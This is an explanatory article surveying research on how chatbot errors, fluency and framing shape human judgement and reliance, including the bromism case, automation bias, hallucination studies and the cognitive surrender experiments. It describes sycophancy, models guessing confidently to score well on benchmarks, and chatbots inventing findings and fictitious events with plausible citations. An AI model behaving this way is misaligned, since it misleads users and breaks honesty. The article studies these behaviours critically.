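# How errors and framing in chatbot answers shape human judgement

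## What does it mean to rely on a chatbot as an epistemic partner?

"Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief. An epistemic partner is something a person consults while working out what to believe, not only a tool for a fixed task. People ask chatbots, which are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language, about facts, symptoms, household repairs and moral questions, and they form some of their beliefs from the replies. Some replies are wrong, and others are accurate but slanted. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on how people respond to such replies. They borrow much of their vocabulary from older research on how pilots use automated aids and how wording affects choices.

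*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who used a chatbot in this way. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) but could find advice only on reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. He read in a ChatGPT answer that bromide can replace chloride, bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months. Then he went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, staff placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of normal is 7.3. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

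Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the man's conversation, so nobody knows exactly what he read. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They think the text he saw probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been true, and the harm came from an interpretive error (a distortion of meaning hidden by a well-formed answer) rather than a predictive error (a mismatch with a checkable fact). It is also unclear how much the chatbot contributed, because this is a single case without a chat log and he had the idea of removing chloride before he asked.

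### How a chatbot differs from a search engine and a calculator

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings. Developers tune these settings by having the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further, often on people's ratings of its replies, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. To produce a reply, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) write this probability as *P*(*w* | *c*), where *w* is the token and *c* is the text so far. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process doesn't check the sentence against the world,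 though developers can add an external check, for example by having the system look up documents first.

A search engine finds and ranks documents that other people wrote, and leaves the user to open several and decide which to believe. A chatbot writes a single answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that the differences between the sources disappear in that answer. Many chatbots now search the web and attach links, which makes them more like search engines for readers who open the links.

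A calculator follows a fixed procedure that gives the correct result for any sum within its range, so its users need to check only what they typed. But a chatbot will produce a grammatical, confident-sounding paragraph on almost any subject, and it reads much the same whether or not the content is right.

### How many people ask

In a June 2026 poll by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of American adults said they use chatbots, compared with 49% in February. The figure for August 2024 was 33%, but Pew then asked whether people had *ever* used one, which is easier to say yes to, so the real growth is probably larger. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on the February survey, reports that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information and 13% to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which means many people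 read machine-written answers without ever opening a chatbot.

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter do so to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among these users, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and 5% call it unhelpful. OpenAI counts 40 million people worldwide who ask ChatGPT a healthcare question each day, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026).

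Users seem aware that a helpful chatbot isn't necessarily accurate. In an earlier Pew survey, covered by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found the tools very convenient. None of these surveys can show whether people acted on what they read.

### Reliance and automation bias

Reliance means adopting a chatbot's answer, or moving one's own answer towards it. Adopting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means adopting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. How often people agree with a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90 questions out of 100. Someone who adopts every answer also gets 90 right, quite possibly more than they would have managed alone, but has overrelied on all ten wrong answers.

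Researchers found this pattern in cockpits long before chatbots. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues put airline-type pilots through simulated flights. They traced the errors to people using the system's prompts as a shortcut instead of watching closely and thinking through the information themselves. They distinguished commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because no prompt appeared.

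In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both. Eighty students performed flight tasks on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, reported waypoints on a map and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and displayed instructions. These students knew the aid could err and that the gauges and map never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and displayed a wrong instruction for six more.

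The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was usually right. They followed it despite underestimating its reliability, which they put at about 82% on average when it was 94%, so the low accuracy ratings in the Pew survey are less reassuring than they might seem.

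In a second experiment, Skitka found that neither adding another crew member nor printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a difference. Explaining the two kinds of error to students in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

People may follow a wrong instruction when the right information is available because they see the contrary evidence and discount it, or because they never look at it. To separate these explanations, Skitka asked 61 students to imagine supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. On a scale from −1 (always siding with the gauges) to +1 (always siding with the computer), the average was 0.04. The students leaned towards whichever source called for a shutdown, but showed no general preference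 for the computer. Skitka concluded that automation bias comes mostly from not looking at the contrary evidence. Answers to a written scenario are fairly weak evidence about real control rooms, but if the conclusion holds, it is a concern for chatbot users, because a chat window has no separate instruments to check an answer against. The man with the sodium bromide would have had to look elsewhere to find out that it was toxic.

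His mistake resembles a commission error. A lawsuit that Reuters covered in July 2026 concerns something closer to an omission. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT described tenderness in his groin as probably not dangerous, one day before he went into hospital with blood clots in his lungs. OpenAI's spokesman said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Omissions may matter more as models improve. In an informal test in October 2026, described in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth put the salt question to four chatbots. None repeated the bromide mistake, but Illingworth complained about what they left out. A missing warning is harder for a reader to notice than a strange recommendation.

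### Algorithm aversion

People can also trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Their participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the model forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. However, Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

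These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion to algorithms among people who had seen them err, whereas participants in Logg's main experiments saw no record of the algorithm's errors. People who ask a chatbot questions whose answers they cannot check will often never learn that an answer was wrong, so they may rarely see the errors that put people off algorithms. This is a conjecture, and chatbots' reputation for making things up could produce some aversion by itself.

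### Framing effects

An answer can also steer a reader without containing an error. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how someone presents or selects information, with the underlying facts unchanged. The standard demonstration is the disease problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine an outbreak expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain in one and, in the other, a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only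 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Saving 200 out of 600 leaves 400 dead, so the two certain options are equivalent, and so are the two gambles. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. The effect is real, but probably smaller than they first measured. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment across dozens of samples and found an effect roughly half as large. The psychologist David Mandel has also objected that many readers take "200 will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, in which case the two versions do not state quite the same facts. Any writer, or any system that composes an answer, has to choose between "saved" and "die". Someone who reads a single answer may therefore see only one wording, when ten search results might have included both.

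### The dispute over the word "partner"

Calling a chatbot a partner suggests that it takes part in the inquiry. Katherine Collins and colleagues defend that ambition in *Building Machines That Learn and Think with People* (2024). They want systems that understand the person, that the person can understand, and that share with the person a good enough grasp of the world. They think existing systems meet these standards only some of the time. The best argument for calling a chatbot a partner is based on what it can do. A useful colleague raises considerations one had missed, answers follow-up questions and objects to bad reasoning, and a chatbot can do a fair amount of this, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. People don't normally inspect the inner workings of their other sources either. On the reliabilist view of knowledge, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s,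 a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, and a source with a good enough record could count as reliable without judging anything.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a language model produces text that resembles judgement without judging. They divide human judgement into seven stages and find a "fault line" at each.

| Fault line | Human judgement | Language model, on their account |
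|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Starts from perception and social life | Starts from text |
| Parsing | Takes in a whole situation | Cuts a string into tokens |
| Experience | Draws on memories and learned concepts | Draws on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Has goals and emotions | Has neither |
| Causality | Reasons about causes | Depends on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notices doubt and can suspend judgement | Must always produce an output |
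| Value | Has something at stake | Has nothing at stake |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' best argument would hold even if every chatbot answer were correct. Readers take fluency and confidence as signs that a speaker knows the subject. This works tolerably well with people, because those qualities often accompany knowledge, but a language model produces fluent, confident text whether or not the content is right. So the reader gets the feeling of knowing without having weighed any evidence. The researchers call this condition "epistemia". It is close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, except that Quattrociocchi and colleagues blame the system's design more than the user's habits.

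This argument seems stronger about readers than about machines. A model does pick its words from a probability distribution, but computing those probabilities could involve working out the right answer before writing it down one token at a time. The claim that models have no internal measure of their own uncertainty also goes too far. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could estimate fairly well which of their own answers were correct. People also skip the work of judgement when they rely on other people, as a patient does in taking a doctor's word.

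The doctor, though, is accountable for the advice, and would probably have behaved differently in the salt case. Eichenberger and colleagues presume that a medical professional would have asked why anyone wanted to replace chloride. Collins and colleagues want a partner to understand the person it works with. By that standard, ChatGPT 3.5 fell short when it answered Eichenberger and colleagues without asking why they wanted to know.

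## Which errors in chatbot answers go unnoticed, and why?

Whether readers notice an error depends partly on what they must do to find it. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in April 2026 to summarise a research paper that Illingworth had written with a colleague. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The two had in fact run poetry workshops with two community groups and analysed the poems to learn what people thought about environmental change. They had not studied memory, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper. Illingworth caught the mistake only because the paper was familiar, and remarks that a precise number makes a sentence seem as if someone has checked it.

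This was a predictive error because it conflicts with a fact anyone can look up. Illingworth always asks for the original source, which takes about two minutes. A reader who did the same here would find no such number.

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee looked for errors that are harder to spot. They gave scientific abstracts and articles to ten language models and analysed almost 5,000 of the summaries, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. A typical error was a change of tense, from saying that a treatment *was* effective in the study to saying that it *is* effective. No number is wrong and the source exists, but a finding about the patients in one trial has become a claim about everybody who might take the drug. To find this kind of interpretive error, a reader has to open the paper, compare the wording and understand why the tense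 matters.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Plausibility as Failure*, and call errors like the change of tense "hermeneutic", after the theory of interpretation. The boundary isn't sharp. Peters and Chin-Yee were able to count overgeneralised conclusions, so someone with the source and enough training can check those too. The practical difference is probably that an invented number takes much less work to check than a sentence that is nearly what the source says.

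### Why wrong answers read well

Learning to predict the next piece of text, the first stage of training, teaches a language model some things much better than others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of the difference. (A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model.) Their approach is to compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Any model that writes text can also be used as a sorter, by checking whether it gives a statement a probability above some threshold. If the model sorts badly, then it must also be giving a fair amount of probability to false statements, and it will sometimes write them. On a sorting test where half the statements are true, they show that

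error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − small corrections.

The corrections are small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, and when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur millions of times, so a large model can tell good grammar from bad almost perfectly, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues' result implies that after this first stage of training a model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, while still getting the grammar right. This helps explain why fluency is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is right, since the model learned good writing most thoroughly.

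In the second stage, raters compare pairs of answers, and another model (the "reward model") learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then tune the chatbot to score well with the reward model. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. A plausible made-up answer can then score higher than one that admits ignorance. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists as a separate source of error. This preference encourages sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

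Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination that remains after this training to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing a birthday correctly. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains when it is uncertain.

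OpenAI published an example alongside the paper, using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the older model ranks two points higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

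Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right would then score *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average by answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that guessed the birthday with 30% confidence would lose 1.8 points on average, so it would do better not to answer.

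This would help only if models can tell when they are likely to be wrong, and Kadavath and colleagues' results suggest that large models can do so fairly well. However, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. They define a hallucination as any departure from the correct output, which on a strict reading includes "I don't know". Their theorem does not give the error rate on questions that people actually ask, so it leaves open the possibility of a chatbot that rarely misleads anyone.

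### How often chatbots err

Published error rates vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) describes a test in which seven researchers put 50 health questions to each of five popular chatbots. Experts rated about 20% of the answers "highly problematic" and a further 30% "somewhat problematic", so "wrong" in the headline overstates what they found. The researchers also chose questions that invite misinformation. Eickhoff's example asks which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer, and a good answer would have to challenge the question. Half is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots get ordinary health questions wrong.

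For news, the largest test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a serious problem with sources in 31%. A significant problem could be a false statement, a missing source, an opinion presented as fact or a lack of context. heise online's *AI and Hallucinations* reports about 37% for the same four assistants, down from about half in an earlier round.

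Oliveira and colleagues also cite the broadcasters' study, but write that source errors were responsible for 31% of all *problems*, whereas the broadcasters' figure was 31% of all *answers*. The number is correct, but they misstate what it is a percentage of. This is an interpretive error of the kind the researchers were studying, and it shows that people also make such errors without help from a chatbot.

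Peters and Chin-Yee found that, in the worst case, 73% of summaries contained inaccurate conclusions, including conclusions broader than the original paper supports. Volk and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT about scientific topics with a broad consensus and found that only 0.6% of the academic references it gave were invented. A chatbot could cite only real papers and still overstate the findings of every one, so a low rate of invented references doesn't show that its summaries are accurate.

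The models behind these figures date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are probably more accurate, so the figures don't measure how likely a leading chatbot's answer is to be wrong in December 2026. But Illingworth's experience in April 2026 shows that invented findings have not disappeared.

Users can report only the errors they noticed, so asking them how many they have met would give an incomplete count. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed 192 users. Among those who had encountered hallucinations, more than half recognised them by the poor quality of the content. Such reports would mostly miss false statements in answers that looked good. About half of the participants said their experience of hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, while 31% described a significant loss. Some of those who described a loss had apparently never heard of hallucinations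 until the survey showed them an example.

### What a team of researchers missed

Oliveira and colleagues wanted to know which errors people overlook even when they are looking for them. The six researchers, four doctoral candidates and two professors, worked in communication technology at the University of Aveiro in Portugal. One acted as manager, three as evaluators and two as analysts. They tried six chatbots in February 2025 and chose ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat.

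The manager put each question to each of the four chatbots in a new conversation, removed the chatbot's name and passed the answer on. The evaluators judged the answers without seeing one another's judgements. The analysts judged the same answers themselves before reading the evaluators' scores and comments, so that hindsight would not make the errors look obvious. The three rounds, held in different months, used 23 prompts and produced 92 answers.

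| Round | Prompts | Subject | The evaluators' task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Mostly real events with no single right answer, such as the public health problem that marred the 2024 Olympics | Score each named criterion from 1 to 5 and explain the score |
| 2 | 7 | Everyday problems, such as passengers' rights when a bus is late | Score from 1 to 5 in reply to questions, with the names of the criteria removed |
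| 3 | 6 | Questions meant to mislead, several about things that do not exist | Say yes or no to the presence of errors and describe them |

The evaluators were supposed to judge qualities such as correctness, relevance, depth and bias separately, but their written explanations show that they often didn't. When scoring correctness, they commented on how deep or consistent the answer was, and when scoring relevance, on whether it was biased. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators formed one overall impression of how complete, clear and natural an answer was, and let it determine the separate scores.

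The evaluators also disagreed in their scores. In the second round, the team asked for help with a travel schedule. One evaluator gave an answer the lowest score for relevance because it lacked a train schedule. Another gave it a middling score and complained that it lacked a timetable and costs. The third gave it full marks and no comment.

Length impressed the evaluators. One marked down an answer that the analysts considered clear and complete, writing that "the data is not fully justified as the response is too brief". Gemini used 1,551 words to explain the rights of delayed bus passengers, where Le Chat used 386 and the other two a little over 900 each. The analysts found that Gemini's extra words added little, and that the evaluators did not always object to its poor support. (Steyvers and colleagues have also found, in a larger study, that longer answers make users more confident without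 being more accurate.)

References had a similar effect. Evaluators tended to give credit for the number of sources, including some that were irrelevant or would not open. They also rarely reported information that did not fit the question. For example, when asked to plan a trip to Japan in mid-May to see the cherry blossom, Le Chat suggested three blossom festivals held at other times and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by then.

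The third round contained the study's best-known example, a question about the changes introduced by a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Le Chat answered that UNESCO had adopted the charter in May 2025 and described its effects. Gemini correctly said that the charter did not exist, but then used other documents to list changes UNESCO had made in the field. The analysts considered this list speculation, since a nonexistent charter cannot have changed anything, but none of the three evaluators objected to it.

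Oliveira and colleagues interpret this silence as people accepting whatever is convincing. But Gemini had corrected the false assumption, and someone who asks about a non-existent charter might well want to know what UNESCO has really done. An evaluator could have noticed the shift and thought it helpful. Gemini failed more clearly when asked about an equally fictitious summit on AI and democracy in Brussels. It described the event, listed the outcomes and cited credible sources that covered the topics but not the summit. A reader who checked only whether the links worked would have found nothing wrong.

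The study suggests how errors slip past people, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do. It had no control group and only three evaluators, all colleagues of the analysts who decided what counted as an error. To show that fluency hides errors, the team would have needed to present the same errors in both fluent and clumsy prose. They also changed the questions, the scales and the number of prompts between rounds, so if the evaluators became less careful over time, the cause could have been tiredness, harder questions or a different form. Both evaluators and analysts reported being overwhelmed by the work. In the first round, nobody could assess the citations because of a mistake in pasting them.

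The evaluators' ratings also don't measure whether they believed the answers. Someone can give an answer four out of five for clarity without believing it, or believe a claim from an answer they found tedious. The experiment's summary table lists Claude and Copilot in place of DeepSeek and Le Chat, but the results discuss DeepSeek and Le Chat at length, so the table is probably wrong.

Specialists can miss errors even in their own subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed a language model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. Without guidance, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination. They mostly missed invented citation details, although one expert noticed errors in their own name. When the researchers then supplied a checklist of error types, five experts identified invented citation details.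 Some of this improvement may have come from taking a second look, but it suggests that the experts were able to find these errors and had not thought to look for them. Skitka concluded much the same about people who failed to check their gauges.

### Does good prose hide errors?

Oliveira and colleagues' central claim is that errors become harder to identify as language gets more fluent. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) comes closer to testing this, with an experiment on machine translation. Participants read a series of translations and rated their trust in the system after each one. After three translations, some saw one in clumsy English, while others saw one that read well but misrepresented the original. The clumsy translation reduced average trust from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one reduced it by only 0.21, which the researchers could not distinguish from the change in a control group.

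This fits the claim, but the researchers suggest that readers may either care more about fluency than accuracy or find accuracy harder to judge. The second explanation seems more charitable and at least as likely, because readers can see bad grammar on the page but not a mistranslation. The pilot study used translations from before modern chatbots, and finding no clear effect in a small sample does not prove that there was none.

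Readers can detect some errors even in well-written answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers that were genuine or contained a minor or major hallucination. On average, people rated the genuine answers as the most accurate, followed by those with minor hallucinations, then those with major ones. A small falsehood in an otherwise correct answer is more likely to go unnoticed than a large one. This is worrying because better models may make a larger share of their mistakes in this form.

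Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested conversational tone, which differs from fluency, in an experiment described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a prepared list, received false information in either a more or a less conversational style, and then rated the chatbot's credibility.

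People who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation makes people less guarded by weakening the common prejudice that machines lack human intuition and cannot make subjective judgements. McVerry reports the direction of the effect but not its size, which could be modest.

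A larger problem is that every answer in the experiment was false, so greater trust always counted as a mistake. A friendly tone might raise trust in true answers just as much. It would then make people more accepting in general but no worse at telling true answers from false ones, and whether it did harm would depend on how often the chatbot was right.

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave participants a difficult quiz and help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong and was either polite or neutral in tone. The researchers used signal detection analysis to separate sensitivity, which is how well a person distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, from bias, which is how ready the person is to call any answer wrong. A simple count of caught errors mixes the two, because someone who rejects every answer catches every error but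 has no sensitivity. People with the polite chatbot were slightly more sensitive to its errors than people with the neutral one.

The two experiments are compatible, since politeness is only one part of a conversational style, and credibility and sensitivity are different measures. But given Pak and colleagues' result, it is hard to argue that a pleasant manner always hides errors. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a conversational style can make some false health claims more believable.

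Liao and Sundar also tested whether people would check an answer if checking were easy. They randomly gave participants one of four versions of the chatbot. One had a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Two had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer; users had to click it before continuing in one version, but clicking was optional in the other. The fourth had no verification feature. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who saw only the icon.

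People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so simply comparing them with the others could exaggerate the button's effect. The compulsory version avoids this problem because everyone who received it had to click. Half of the people given the choice did not look, although the check took one click and the subject was their health. This is more informative than the drop in trust, since it's unsurprising that people trust a chatbot less after learning that its answer was unsupported.

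Checking an ordinary chatbot's answer usually takes more than one click. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using language models of their choice to find information for their work. The models often left it unclear where a statement came from, and some answers did not match the sources they cited. To catch a mismatch, participants had to read the source as well, which is much of the work people use a chatbot to avoid.

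## How often do people follow a wrong answer, and when is that a mistake?

Suppose someone answers 100 questions, each with two options, and consults a chatbot that is right on 80 of them. The questions fall into four groups, depending on whether the chatbot was right and whether the user's final answer matches the chatbot's.

| | User's final answer matches | User's final answer differs |
|---|---|---|
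| Chatbot right (80 questions) | 72: appropriate reliance | 8: underreliance |
| Chatbot wrong (20 questions) | 15: overreliance | 5: appropriate reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user followed, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The underreliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejected, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Researchers often measure the two separately, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Both are needed, because a user who rejects every answer has an overreliance rate of zero, and a user who follows every answer has an underreliance rate of zero.

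### Why agreement overstates reliance

This user agreed with the chatbot on 87 questions, but may have reached many of those answers alone. To find out, many experimenters have people answer once, see the advice and then answer again, a design borrowed from older research on human advice. Suppose the user's first answers matched the chatbot's on 65 questions. That leaves 35 disagreements, and the user switched to the chatbot's answer on 22 of them, or 63%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this percentage the switch fraction and reports it alongside the rate of agreement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only over cases where the human and AI recommendations differ.

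Users' first answers, given before they see the chatbot's, also help to separate good switches from bad ones. Suppose the chatbot was right in 24 of the disagreements and the user in the other 11. The user switched on 16 of the 24 (67%) and kept their own answer on five of the 11 (45%). The user would have scored 67 alone, 77 with help and 80 by always copying the chatbot. Of the 15 wrong answers that count as overreliance, nine were mistakes the user had made before seeing the chatbot's answer.

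Researchers disagree about which of these numbers measures appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main views. The traditional view counts every right final answer, which would give this user 77%. Another counts only disagreements, which gives the separate figures of 67% and 45%. The third sorts outcomes by whether the person's choice was beneficial or detrimental. Comparing rates of "appropriate reliance" between papers is therefore risky without checking the definitions.

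For numerical estimates, the usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a town has 20,000 residents, reads a chatbot's answer of 30,000 and settles on 26,000, the weight given to the advice is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so it covers only disagreements. The weight doesn't depend on the true answer. If the town has 22,000 residents, this person's error grew from 2,000 to 4,000, but the weight would be the same if the chatbot had been exactly right.

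### Shaw and Nave's experiments

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the best-known measurements of how often people follow a chatbot's wrong answers. The study used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

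In Study 1, 359 people answered the questions in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) on the same screen, which they could consult as much as they liked or ignore. Instructions hidden from the participants made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each question, with a short explanation.

People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include the nearly half of questions on which they never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time.

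The last figure is the most widely repeated. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time, but that rate covers only the questions on which they opened the chat. They opened it on 52.8% of the questions with a wrong AI answer, so they followed the wrong answer on about 42% of those questions.

Even this lower figure overstates how many errors the chatbot caused. The planted error was the answer that intuition suggests, so many people who gave it would have given it anyway. Shaw and Nave did not ask people for their own answer before they could consult the chatbot, so the drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better guide. If having the chat available made no difference to people who left it closed, the whole drop of 14.3 points came from the 52.8% of questions on which they opened it. That is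 about 27 right answers lost for every 100 consultations, although people followed the wrong answer in 80 of them. By this rough calculation, about a third of the wrong answers that people followed replaced a right one, which is still a large effect for a few lines of text about a short puzzle.

### Time pressure, incentives and feedback

Study 2 had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds for each question. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed question, which served as the baseline. The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People under the limit opened the chat slightly less often (49.9% of questions against 53.9%) and followed faulty advice about as often (72.3% against 74.6%), although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on the chatbot more. The limit reduced accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

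Correct chatbot answers offset the effect of time pressure. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under time pressure was 71.3% when its answers were correct and 12.1% when they were faulty. These people chose to use the chatbot, so they may differ from other participants, but the gap between the two scores doesn't depend on that choice because the chatbot's accuracy was randomly assigned.

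Study 3 tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Of 450 online participants, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. This raised rejection of faulty advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. These participants also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't become more suspicious of everything. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, their results can't show which of the two mattered.

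People given incentives and feedback rejected faulty advice twice as often as the control group, but their accuracy with that advice was still only 45.5%, compared with 30.7% for the control group. On the question without a chatbot, they got 64.2% right, compared with 42.4% for the control group. Faulty advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group with incentives and feedback, which had more right answers to lose, and by about 12 points in the control group. The baselines are imprecise because they rest on one question per person, but there's no sign that incentives and feedback made faulty advice harmless.

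### Who was most susceptible

In all three studies, people who reported more trust in AI were more affected by whether the chatbot was right. Among people who opened the chat in Study 1, one standard deviation more trust (roughly the gap between an average person and someone more trusting than five out of six people) went with about 3.5 times the odds of following a faulty answer. People who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) were less likely to follow one. People who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition) used the chat less and did better on questions the chatbot got wrong. Once they had opened the chat, though, they were not clearly less likely to follow faulty advice.

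These are correlations, and two of them have fairly ordinary explanations. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. Someone who is good at puzzles is more likely to know the right answer already, and can then easily reject a wrong one without being especially wary of AI.

### Did the participants stop thinking?

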